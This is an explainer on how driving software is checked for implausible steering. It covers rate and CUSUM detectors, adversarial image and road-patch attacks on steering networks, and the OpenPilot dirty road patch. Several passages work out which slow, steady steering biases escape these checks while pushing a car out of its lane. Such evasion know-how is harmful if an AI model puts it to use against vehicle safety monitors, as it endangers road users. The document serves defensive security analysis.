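# Action-consistency checks on end-to-end and lane-keeping driving policies

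## How driving systems choose actions and how those actions are checked

Driving software turns data from a car's cameras and other sensors into steering, throttle and brake commands. Neural networks do much of this work, and an attacker can cause them to make wrong decisions by changing what the camera sees, for example with a printed sign or a patch on the road surface. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) was an early demonstration in which changes to the simulated road scene sent cars out of their lanes and into crashes. Many defences inspect the image, but an action-consistency check flags a driving system's outputs when they are implausible given its recent outputs, the car's motion or an independent reference. How much the check can catch depends heavily on which output it examines, so this section starts with how the software is designed.

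### The lane-centering pipeline

A lane-centering system is a driver-assistance feature that detects lane lines by camera and steers the car to stay between them. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes its function as continuous lateral control within the travel lane. The human driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment. The best documented example is OpenPilot, open-source software from the company comma.ai that runs on a dashcam and steers many ordinary car models. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the version released in December 2019 and describes each step from camera image to steering.

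Twenty times a second, a neural network receives a camera frame and features carried over from the previous frame. It predicts three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line, and the path a driver would take. Each curve has 192 points spaced one metre apart and a measure of confidence. The software fits a cubic polynomial to each curve and takes a weighted average of the three to get the desired path. When confidence in the lane lines is low, the predicted path gets more weight.

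A controller then computes the desired steering angle from the path. OpenPilot used model predictive control (MPC), which searches for the steering that will follow the path most closely over the next stretch of road, given the car's speed and physical constraints.

The car does not jump to that angle. A separate loop runs 100 times a second, five steps per camera frame, and moves the steering by at most 0.25° per step. This is a rate limit, a cap that clips a command's change per time step. Writing dₜ for the desired angle and uₜ for the actuated steering angle, the one the car applies after limits,

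uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + clip(dₜ − uₜ₋₁, −0.25°, +0.25°).

A rate limit alters the command and need not raise an alarm. That matters later.

OpenPilot no longer works this way. According to comma.ai's 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, in 2021 the company began shipping models that ignore lane lines. The current network still predicts lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen.

### End-to-end policies

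End-to-end policies replaced the pipeline. Each is a neural network that maps sensor input directly to steering and speed commands or to a planned path. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai trains such a policy by having it drive in a simulation generated by a second network. The company then uses the trained policy in a driver-assistance product.

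Some driving policies output commands directly. The policy in *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, outputs low-level controls with no separate planner in between. Others output waypoints, which are future positions that a separate controller turns into steering and speed. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter driving model that predicts trajectories along with high-level decisions such as yielding or changing lane. The split between policy and controller can change as a system develops. Older OpenPilot models predicted where a human would be, and a model predictive controller (MPC) worked out a feasible way to get there. *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai's notes on a 2025 release, recounts how the company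 first moved the steering MPC out of the car and into training, then replaced it with a learned planner.

Losing the middle stages makes driving systems harder to check. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, points out that many existing detectors need intermediate results such as bounding boxes or classification scores, which end-to-end pipelines do not expose. In its survey of monitors that run while the car drives, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists tests that instead compare a planned trajectory with the predicted motion of nearby road users. For models that write out their reasoning, it adds a test of whether the trajectory matches the manoeuvre just described in that reasoning.

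### Where a check can sit

The lane-centering pipeline has five natural places for a check, and the same corrupted camera frame looks different at each. In an example from Sato and colleagues, the false lane lines are so bent that the controller commands 90° of steering. The last two rows of the table give their figures for a car at about 72 km/h.

| Point | What a check there can examine | Effect of one corrupted frame |
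|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | Shape, position, confidence | The lines bend; confidence may drop |
| Desired path | Sideways offset of the path ahead | The path bends, by an amount that depends on the weights |
| Desired steering angle | The angle the software requests | Jumps to 90° |
| Actuated steering angle | The angle the car applies | Moves by at most 1.25° |
| The car's motion | Heading, yaw rate, lateral position | At most 0.3 mm of sideways movement |

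A waypoint policy doesn't produce lane lines that can be tested, and its waypoints replace the desired path. For a policy that outputs steering directly, only the bottom three rows apply.

The rate limit causes the jump between the third row and the fourth. A test for sudden changes would trigger immediately on the desired angle, but on the actuated angle it would detect only steps of 0.25°, the same as during a brisk, legitimate correction. The limit therefore protects the car from a single bad frame but also removes the most obvious sign of it. If the bad frames continue, the actuated angle climbs in permitted steps.

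comma.ai's steering limit serves a different purpose. The company's documentation page *Safety* says the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. Based on the ISO standards the company follows, the page says the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that a separate device between the software and the car enforces the restrictions on steering messages, and that this protection does not depend on the neural network. No camera image can therefore change the limits. However, the device has no information about where the lane is, and 0.9 seconds is well under the average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues use.

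Upstream signals can also give earlier warning. In *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) ran OpenPilot in a simulator against the dirty road patch, a printed road surface that bends the detected lane lines. Lane confidence fell sharply as the car approached the patch, before the car began to deviate, so a check on the car's motion would not have detected the attack at that point.

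### Four tests

Once a designer has picked a quantity, the test itself is usually simple. Let uₜ be the value at time step t.

A **range check** tests that the output lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. It alarms when uₜ < u_min or uₜ > u_max.

A **rate check** raises an alarm when the output changes by more than a set amount d from one time step to the next, that is, when |uₜ − uₜ₋₁| > d.

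The other two tests usually work on a residual, rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ, which is the difference between a measurement yₜ and the value ŷₜ predicted by a model of the car. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) computes the prediction with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate of the system's state with each new measurement. Without an attack, its residual is noise around zero.

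A **window average** detector raises an alarm when the mean absolute value of the last ℓ residuals exceeds a threshold w: (|rₜ| + |rₜ₋₁| + … + |rₜ₋ℓ₊₁|)/ℓ > w. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, analyse a similar detector that sums squared residuals, scaled by their normal spread. With a window of length one, this detector tests only the current residual.

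**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, adds up residuals above an allowance b and alarms when the total passes a threshold h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b), with an alarm when Sₜ > h.

After an alarm, the sum resets to zero. The allowance b is needed because |rₜ| is never negative. Murguia and Ruths explain that if b is too small, the sum grows until it crosses the threshold, however high, and the detector raises alarms on a healthy system. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average of |rₜ| is about 0.8σ, so b must be larger than that.

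All numbers in this example, including the settings, are invented. A car drives along a straight road, so the model predicts a steering-wheel angle of 0° and the residual equals the angle itself. One series has a spike at frame 5, and the other has a constant bias of about 1° from frame 3 on. The checks use a range of ±10°, a rate threshold of 2°, a four-frame window with a threshold of 0.95°, and a CUSUM with b = 0.5° and h = 3°.

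| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: angle (°) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spike: window average | – | – | – | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Spike: CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Bias: angle (°) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
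| Bias: window average | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Bias: CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | reset |

The range check flags neither series, because 3° and 1° are ordinary steering angles. The rate check catches the spike twice, on the way up (3.2°) and on the way down (2.7°), but misses the bias, whose largest step is 1.4°. The two tests that use history, the window average and CUSUM, catch the bias and miss the spike. The bias triggers the window average at frame 6 and CUSUM at frame 9, while averaging over four frames reduces the spike to 0.90°, just under the threshold. A 4° spike would have triggered every check except the range check.

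With a smaller steady bias of 0.7°, the window average never raises an alarm, but the CUSUM total grows by 0.2° per frame and raises one after 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds at OpenPilot's camera rate. With a steady bias of 0.45°, each residual is smaller than the allowance, so the total doesn't grow and CUSUM raises no alarm, however long the bias lasts.

Control engineers divide such tests into stateless ones, which use only the current step, and stateful ones, which also use information from earlier steps. Work published by NIST, the US standards institute, in 2016 found that stateful tests perform better than the more common stateless ones. One reason, according to Tunga and colleagues, is that designers typically set the allowance of CUSUM, a stateful test, lower than the threshold of a single-step test, so the largest constant error that escapes CUSUM is also smaller. Small errors can still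 escape, though, and they add up in a moving car.

### From steering error to displacement

How fast they add up follows from the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a two-wheeler, with one steered front wheel and one fixed rear wheel, and ignores tyre slip. Sato and colleagues use it to simulate how a car moves under attack. Let v be the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the angle of the front road wheel in radians. The heading ψ changes at the rate v·tan δ/L. The car moves sideways at v·sin ψ. For small angles tan δ ≈ δ and sin ψ ≈ ψ, and together these give

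lateral acceleration ≈ v²δ/L.

Lateral position is the double integral of that acceleration, so if δ is constant, the sideways displacement after time t is ½(v²δ/L)t². It grows with the square of both time and speed.

The angles in the series above are those of the steering wheel. The road wheels turn much less, by a factor called the steering ratio. If the steering ratio is 15, the wheelbase 2.7 m and the speed 20 m/s (72 km/h), the 0.45° bias that CUSUM never flags becomes 0.03° at the road wheels. This produces a lateral acceleration of 0.08 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. The car is 4 cm off its path after one second and 97 cm off after five. At 30 m/s, it would be more than 2 m off after five seconds.

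A three-degree spike lasting one 50-millisecond frame moves the car less than a millimetre during that frame. It leaves the car pointing slightly the wrong way, so the displacement keeps growing, but in proportion to time rather than to its square. The spike triggers the rate check, yet after five seconds it has displaced the car by about 13 cm, roughly a seventh as far as the disturbance that triggered no check.

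The same formula reproduces the figure in the earlier table. An actuated change of 1.25° at the steering wheel, held for one frame, displaces the car by about 0.27 mm, consistent with Sato and colleagues' limit of 0.3 mm. If the steering angle increases at the maximum permitted rate for one second, the acceleration keeps rising and the car moves about 0.7 m sideways, assuming no other limit applies.

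All of these displacements assume that nothing corrects the car's path. In normal driving, the camera detects the car approaching a lane line and the controller steers back. The controller would also steer against a fault in the steering motor. False lane lines are worse because the controller measures its error against them, so it can keep the car centred in a lane that does not exist.

### The price of a threshold

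A tighter threshold would catch smaller errors but also flag more legitimate driving. On a sharp bend with a radius of 50 m, taken at 36 km/h, the bicycle model gives a road-wheel angle of L/R = 0.054 radians, about 3°, which is 46° at the steering wheel with the assumed ratio. The range check at ±10° alarms on every such bend. If the steering takes one second to reach that angle, it moves 2.3° per frame, so the rate check alarms as well. An evasive swerve of 90° in half a second moves the steering wheel 9° per frame. If a designer raises the rate threshold to 10° to allow the swerve, the check also misses the 3° spike and any other spike up to 10°.

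Narrowing the allowed steering range as speed rises helps a little. A limit of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration allows about 70° of steering wheel angle at 10 m/s but less than 8° at 30 m/s, so this range can be much tighter on a motorway than a fixed one. Checking the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and actual steering, helps more with bends, provided the prediction accounts for the bend. The prediction can get the bend from a map or from the detected lane lines, but an attack that bends the detected lines shifts the prediction and the steering together, so the residual stays small. No model of routine driving would predict a swerve to avoid a child who runs into the road, even though the swerve is the right action.

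A jump in a residual does not show what caused it. In *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*, Lee, Cho and Min (2017) shifted a simulated car's satellite position by 10 m and saw the expected peak in the estimation error. They caution that a weak signal, lost data or a delay can produce the same peak.

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how often the test runs. Tunga and colleagues define this rate as one divided by the average number of measurements between alarms when nothing is wrong. At 20 frames a second, a rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one per hour of driving requires a rate of one in 72,000.

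With CUSUM, too, reducing false alarms delays detection. Under the invented settings, a steady error of 0.55°, barely above the allowance, takes about three seconds to raise an alarm, and by then the car is 44 cm off its path. Doubling the threshold h doubles the delay to about six seconds. Because displacement grows with the square of time, the car is then about 1.7 m off its path, which on most roads puts it in another lane or on the verge.

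## Image perturbations that make a steering network jump

A rate check works best against attacks that change the steering abruptly. The most likely examples are early attacks on steering networks, in which researchers digitally altered the camera image before it reached the network. These attacks are less practical than a printed road patch because they require access to the car's software and full knowledge of the network. But they act directly on the steering output, with no lane lines or planner in between, so a rate check has the best chance of catching them.

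### Early attacks on steering networks

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked networks trained on real road footage from a Udacity competition. Each network predicts a steering angle from one camera image. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the image to push the prediction as far as possible from the correct angle. In the worst case, the squared error rose by a factor of 69.

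A 69-fold rise in squared error means that the angular error became only about 8 times larger. The median factor was 2.43, which makes the angular error about 1.6 times larger. The original errors were also small. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014 in the dataset's units, where 1 stands for 25°, so the angular error was about 3°. In the paper's worked example, the prediction moves by 2°, from −4.25° to −2.25°. A rate check that alarms above 2° per frame would just miss this change.

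The steering test used 100 separate images, so it can't show whether the steering would jump from one frame to the next. The attack was also too slow to run live. In a related test, where the networks only chose between left, straight and right, computing one altered image took about 5 seconds for the smaller network and 25 seconds for the larger.

*Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) tests two attacks on a steering network while the car is moving. The researchers trained the network, which NVIDIA designed, to drive in Udacity's simulator. It outputs a number between −1 (left) and 1 (right), which the paper does not convert to degrees. The image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for every frame, while the image-agnostic attack adds the same perturbation, prepared from a recorded drive, to all frames. The table gives the average absolute change in steering across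 800 attacks, with random noise for comparison.

| Strength | Random noise | Same perturbation for all frames | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At strength 1, the per-frame attack shifted the steering by almost a quarter of its range, and the car left the road within seconds. The fixed perturbation had a weaker effect, making the car hard to control on sharp corners.

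At strengths 4 and 8, the per-frame attack could push the output beyond −1 or 1, which never happened on the unaltered images that Wu and colleagues collected. A simple range check would therefore catch these outputs without false alarms on those images. At lower strengths the outputs can stay in range, so detection depends on how they change over time.

### When a shift becomes a jump

An average shift does not reveal whether the steering jumps. Write yₜ for the network's normal output at frame t and bₜ for the shift that the attack adds. The output then changes from one frame to the next by

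(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) + (bₜ − bₜ₋₁).

A rate check tests this sum, which depends on how much the shift changes from frame to frame, not on how large it is. If an attack shifts the steering by exactly 0.478 in every frame, the second bracket is zero except when the attack starts and stops. The check can catch the start, but after that the output changes as smoothly as in normal driving, even though the car is steering the wrong way.

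In practice, the steering shift varies from frame to frame. For a small perturbation, it is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the change in each pixel times the network's sensitivity to that pixel, and these sensitivities change with the road and its surroundings. A perturbation recomputed for each frame matches that frame's sensitivities, so all the pixels push the steering in the same direction and the shift is large. The shift still varies with the network's overall sensitivity to the frame. A fixed perturbation matches the sensitivities only in part, so many of its effects cancel out and the shift is smaller and usually fluctuates less.

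Suppose both shifts vary by 30% between frames. At strength 1, the per-frame attack would then move the output by about 0.14 from one frame to the next, and the fixed perturbation would move it by about 0.03. A rate check with a threshold of 0.1 would catch the per-frame attack throughout, but the fixed one only when it starts or stops.

This is only a tendency, and a fixed perturbation can push some frames the wrong way. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why its average effect stopped growing beyond strength 2, after which the output became more variable instead. Fixed perturbations can still have large effects. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested two methods for making them on three steering networks. Both shifted the steering by more than 0.3, on the same scale from −1 to 1, for at least 96% of images.

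The attacker's goal also affects how much the steering jumps between frames. Wu and colleagues pushed the steering consistently in one chosen direction, left or right. Chernikova and colleagues maximised the squared error, which is the same for equal errors to the left and right. Their attack could therefore push the steering 2° left in one frame and 2° right in the next, a 4° jump that a rate check would easily catch.

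Attacking only some of the frames also causes jumps, because the steering shift starts and stops with the perturbation. *AD²* found that perturbing intermittent frames was enough to make end-to-end policies drive significantly worse. Its detector examines the camera images, so the study did not test whether the attack could be detected from the steering.

Attacks on newer path-planning models seem steadier. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found almost the same success rate when a deviation had to last five steps in a row as when one step was enough.

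### Painted lines chosen for their effect on the path

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* attacks a driving network by painting black lines on roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, rather than by altering the camera image directly. A painted line stays in view for many frames, and each steering command changes how it looks in the next one. To account for this feedback, the researchers chose the lines by running whole drives in closed loop.

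Three measures for choosing the lines were compared. The first was the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view, with left negative and right positive. The second was the total absolute difference from the steering on a clean drive, and the third was the distance between the attacked and clean paths. The table shows how often the car entered the opposite lane in 600 simulated drives.

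| Measure used to choose the lines | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 82% | 1% | 25% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77% | 100% |
| Distance between paths | 35% | 76% | 40% |

The absolute steering difference led to the most dangerous lines. On right turns, 95% of drives with these lines included a collision, compared with 24% for the distance between paths and under 10% for the steering sum. The most effective lines therefore changed the steering a great deal relative to a clean drive. But a car on a real road has no clean drive to compare with, and the study does not report the frame-to-frame changes that a rate check would test. Still, the study suggests that the network partly mistook the lines for a kerb and steered sharply left where it should have turned right, so some of these attacks may well have caused a visible jump.

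The steering sum failed on the straight road because the network steered back after a successful attack made the car veer off. The left and right angles cancelled out, so the total was close to that of a harmless drive. A check that adds up signed errors would fail in the same way. The CUSUM test described earlier avoids this by adding up absolute errors. On the left turn, a successful attack also changed the throttle and made the car speed up, which no check on steering alone would catch.

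In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make the car take the wrong turn at an intersection without a collision or any other infraction. They succeeded in 26% of attempts to make a right-turning car go straight on, in 1.4% of attempts to make it turn left, and never when they tried to make a car going straight turn left. A successful attack looks like an ordinary manoeuvre, so range and rate checks would probably miss it. Comparing the manoeuvre with the simulator's navigation command to turn right would expose it.

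Painted lines can also be detected from the camera image. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector that measures how much recent images differ from the network's training data. In CARLA, it detected painted lines of this kind without examining the steering.

### Comparing two steering outputs

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a jump check against these attacks, so the evidence is indirect. Such a test would run the check on attacked and clean drives and measure how often it caught the attacks and how often it flagged normal driving.

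Some studies came close to testing action-consistency checks against attacks. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues forced a simulated car to alternate erratically between left and right lane changes. Their detector looked for unusual activity inside the network, with a false positive rate set at 10%. They mention the sequence of actions only as something future detectors could use. *Drive the Thoughts* did not test its comparison of path and reasoning on attacks.

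Deng and colleagues ran the nearest test that reports both detection and false-alarm rates. They passed each image through the steering network twice, once unchanged and once simplified with fewer colours or slight smoothing. Simplifying an image tends to disrupt a fine perturbation but should hardly affect the steering on a normal image. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal images. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught nearly all the attacks but flagged up to 40% of normal images.

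Because this method compares two outputs for the same frame, it can keep detecting a steady shift that a rate check would catch only at the start. But a false positive rate of 5% is a problem, because at 20 frames a second it means one false alarm every second on average. Requiring several alarms in a row might help, but Deng and colleagues tested separate images, so they could not measure this.

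They also found that two of the attacks that computed a new perturbation for each image increased graphics memory use by about 50% on one network, while the fixed perturbations added almost nothing. Monitoring the hardware could therefore reveal some attacks, but it would miss much the same ones as a rate check.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, compared the policy's response to the real frame with its response to a predicted one. A second network takes the last few frames and the actions the agent took, and predicts the current frame. The policy then processes both the real frame xₜ and the predicted frame x̂ₜ. For each, it produces a set of probabilities π over the possible actions. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets and raises an alarm if

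‖π(xₜ) − π(x̂ₜ)‖₁ > H,

where H is a threshold. After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame until the attack ends.

Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari video games, using three kinds of attack and perturbing half of all time steps. Their method generally did better than three detectors that examine one image at a time. They report the results as curves showing the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, not as a single pair of rates. The difference between the two responses also stayed large during attacks lasting 200 frames. This is an advantage over a rate check, which would have little to detect once a steady attack was under way.

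The method depends on the attack fooling the policy but not the network that predicts frames. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. In Pong, they found that detection got worse when the predictions were less accurate, and they expected real-world scenes to be much harder to predict than games. Painted lines on the road would also be hard to detect this way, because a good predictor would include them in the next frame as part of the scene. The policy would then make the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames, and the detector would find no difference.

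Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, built a check that is closer to driving. A separate network learns which steering commands fit which camera images, and the check raises an alarm when the actual command is too far from the one that fits best. In the test, a person steered a small vehicle into a corridor wall, once by turning right too late and once by turning left too early. The check detected both errors, but Patel and colleagues reported no detection or false positive rates and did not alter any images.

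In an image attack, the perturbed image would also reach the monitoring network, but the perturbation might not work on both networks. When Deng and colleagues tested perturbations made for one steering network on another, the perturbations succeeded only 4% of the time on average, although one combination reached 30%. A second network could therefore be a useful reference for detecting digital perturbations, at least while the attacker does not know its details.

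### Checking the heading of another vehicle

One check for physically impossible changes has a measured detection rate, but it tests the vehicles around the car rather than the car's own commands. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied an attack on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. In this attack, objects near a parked car distort the LiDAR's measurement of the parked car's position and heading. The driving software then predicts that the parked car will pull out, and may brake or swerve to avoid it.

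Lou and colleagues noticed that the measured heading often changed wildly and could even reverse between two frames. They used the bicycle model to calculate the largest change that a real vehicle could make:

Δh_max = v·Δt·tan(θ_max)/L,

which is the heading rate given earlier, at the largest steering angle θ_max, multiplied by the time Δt between frames. The detector flags a scene if the heading changes by more than this in at least two frames. It then replaces the suspicious measurements with values that the bicycle model predicts from earlier frames.

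The detector caught 178 of 400 attacked scenes (44.5%), while a general-purpose check on how objects move and change over time caught only 4. The defence reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%. Lou and colleagues report no false positive rate for their detector, so it's unclear how many normal scenes it would flag.

The limit is also generous. With the chosen wheelbase of 2.5 m and maximum steering angle of 1 radian (57°), it allows a vehicle to turn by 36° per metre travelled. The front wheels of most cars turn much less than 57°. A maximum steering angle of 0.6 radians would reduce the limit to 16° per metre and might catch more attacks, but it might also flag more measurement noise.

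The same test, which looks for physically impossible LiDAR measurements, would not work on the car's own motion, because a real car can only move in physically possible ways. To protect the car, the check would have to examine something that comes before the movement, such as the requested steering angle or the planned path. Even then, it would catch only requests that the car could not carry out, and would miss a false steering command that takes the car gently into the next lane.

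### Steering deviations on small robot cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured how different attacks affect the steering of a physical vehicle in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. They used small robot cars that follow a track at 1–2 m/s, and took their main measurements on one of the two models they tried. A neural network picks a target point in the camera image, and a controller steers towards it. They tested each attack in ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

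The paper calls an attack's combined effect on steering, processing time and frame rate its "fingerprint". Steering deviation is the absolute difference from the average steering on clean runs, in the vehicle's own units.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 75% |
| Noise added to the image | 0.196 | 1% |
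| Perturbation computed in one step | 0.272 | 21% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | None |
| Synthetic road image | 0.342 | 1% |
| Perturbation computed in ten steps | 0.419 | 69% |
| Altered steering command | 0.723 | None |

All the attacks raised the average deviation well above normal, but the size of the deviation doesn't identify the cause, because the projected lane lines and the one-step perturbation had almost the same effect on steering. The computer's workload distinguishes them. Of the two, only the perturbation increased the processing time, by about 24%, and lowered the frame rate. The result for altered commands is uncertain because its standard deviation of 0.708 was almost as large as the average.

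The ten-step perturbation seems the easiest for a rate check to catch, because it often made the steering oscillate rapidly. The researchers applied it only to every third frame, so the oscillation may come partly from the perturbation switching on and off. Computing it also increased processing time more than thirtyfold, so a simple timer might detect the attack before any steering check does, if the attacker uses the car's own computer.

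Nguyen and colleagues recommend defences against these attacks but state that they did not deploy or evaluate any of them. They suggest guarding against altered steering commands with fixed bounds, rate limits, kinematic checks (tests of whether the vehicle could physically follow the command) and a comparison with the network's original output. For the ten-step perturbation, they suggest monitoring processing time and stopping any computation that takes too long.

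The altered commands are described as having a large, steady bias. Bounds and rate limits may not be enough to catch it, because such a bias can build up within both. Comparing the command with the network's original output is more promising, because this attack changes the command after the network has produced it. This comparison would not help against a perturbed image or projected lane lines, where the network's original output is already wrong.

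## The dirty road patch attack on OpenPilot's lane centering

A dirty road patch is a printed surface that looks like an ordinary road repair with some dirt on it, and it makes the lane-detection network's output wrong without access to the car's software. Sato and colleagues kept the pattern grey and left the painted lane lines visible, so a driver still sees the correct lane while the network detects one that curves away. They did not test an action-consistency check against the patch, but they measured how fast the car left its lane, what steering the software requested and which safety features reacted, which is enough to infer much of what such a check could have caught.

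### Faster than the driver

The attack succeeds if the lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car's path under attack and its path without the attack, reaches 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds. A Toyota RAV4 is about 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, so when centered it has 0.735 m to spare on each side in a 3.6 m highway lane and 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local lane. At these distances the edge of the car reaches the lane line, and hitting something beyond the line takes a little longer.

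The 2.5 seconds are the average driver's reaction time in a California driver handbook, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance uses 3 seconds. These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that drivers who have handed over the steering need at least as long to take it back. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

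In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patch took 0.887 seconds on average to succeed. A driver who starts to react when the car starts to swerve is therefore about 1.6 seconds too late. At 45 mph, a useful warning would have to come about 32 m before the place where the steering changes. A steering check has nothing to detect that early, so it can help only if the car corrects itself without waiting for the driver.

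Drivers might also notice the patch and take over before it takes effect. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the approach and asked at each one whether they would take the wheel. With the default pattern, fewer than 15% said they would 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about as many as with a plain, clean patch. Even with the most conspicuous pattern, the share stayed below 25% until the patch took effect. The survey excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, so the results describe people who already trust the system.

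In a short companion paper on the survey and the real-car test, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that a suspicious-looking patch would hardly help drivers, even if it put them on alert and they reacted faster. The patch takes effect about one second before the car reaches the line, and moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, so an alert driver would have only a quarter of a second to recognise the problem.

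### Why the patch has to work on many frames

The rate limit makes a single corrupted frame almost harmless, so the patch has to distort the network's output in many consecutive frames while the car moves. The camera's view of the patch in each frame depends on all the earlier steering decisions. If the predicted lane bends left in the first frames, the car turns left, and the next frame shows the patch from further left and at a different angle.

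Sato and colleagues predicted these views by simulating the car's motion with the bicycle model and warping recorded camera images to match each new position. For comparison, they also designed patches to work under small random shifts of a single view, ignoring how steering changes later views. The full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios with the largest patches and 66% with the smallest, compared with 50% and 0% for the simpler method.

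The controller posed a second problem. Designing such a pattern requires calculating how a small change in the image would change the outcome, which is hard because the controller searches for the best steering. The researchers therefore targeted the desired path, which is computed before the controller runs. If the path leans further left at every point ahead of the car, a controller that follows it will steer left.

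The design rewards a strong bend and penalises conspicuous patterns, but it does not keep the steering smooth or small. It also ignores the network's confidence in the lane lines, which later defences exploit. The results therefore describe an attacker who wants the car out of its lane as fast as possible and ignores any checks.

### From a fraction of a millimetre to a lane departure

The rate limit of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds lets the steering wheel turn at up to r = 25° per second, or 0.436 radians per second. The 0.3 mm of sideways movement that Sato and colleagues give for one corrupted frame is consistent with holding the steering wheel at 1.25° for the full 50 milliseconds. In practice, the angle would climb to 1.25° in steps during the frame, and the car would move only about 0.09 mm. Their appendix on OpenPilot's design gives no wheelbase or steering ratio, so the calculations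 here assume a wheelbase L of 2.65 m and a steering ratio n of 15.

Now suppose that every frame pushes the same way and the steering turns at its limit throughout. After time t the road wheels have turned by rt/n, so the lateral acceleration is v²rt/(Ln). Integrating twice gives the deviation:

y = v²rt³/(6Ln).

At 45 mph (20.1 m/s) this comes to about 0.74t³ metres, with t in seconds.

| Time | Steering wheel angle | Lateral acceleration | Deviation so far | Sideways movement in the latest frame |
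|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1.25° | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 0.25 s | 6.25° | 1.1 m/s² | 1.2 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 0.50 s | 12.5° | 2.2 m/s² | 9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 0.75 s | 18.75° | 3.3 m/s² | 31 cm | 6 cm |
| 1.00 s | 25° | 4.4 m/s² | 74 cm | 11 cm |

The car reaches the highway threshold of 0.735 m after almost exactly one second. Twenty separate movements of 0.3 mm would add up to only 6 mm. The deviation is over a hundred times larger because each frame starts with the steering angle and heading from the earlier frames.

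The reported average of 0.887 seconds covers both highways and local roads. The formula gives 0.78 seconds to reach 0.735 m on a highway at 65 mph, and 0.73 seconds to reach 0.285 m on a local road at 45 mph. If those speeds are typical of the recorded drives, the shortest average the rate limit allows is about 0.75 seconds. The patches took only 0.13 seconds longer, which is less than three camera frames. Either the steering turned at its limit after a short delay, or it averaged about 60% of the limit throughout.

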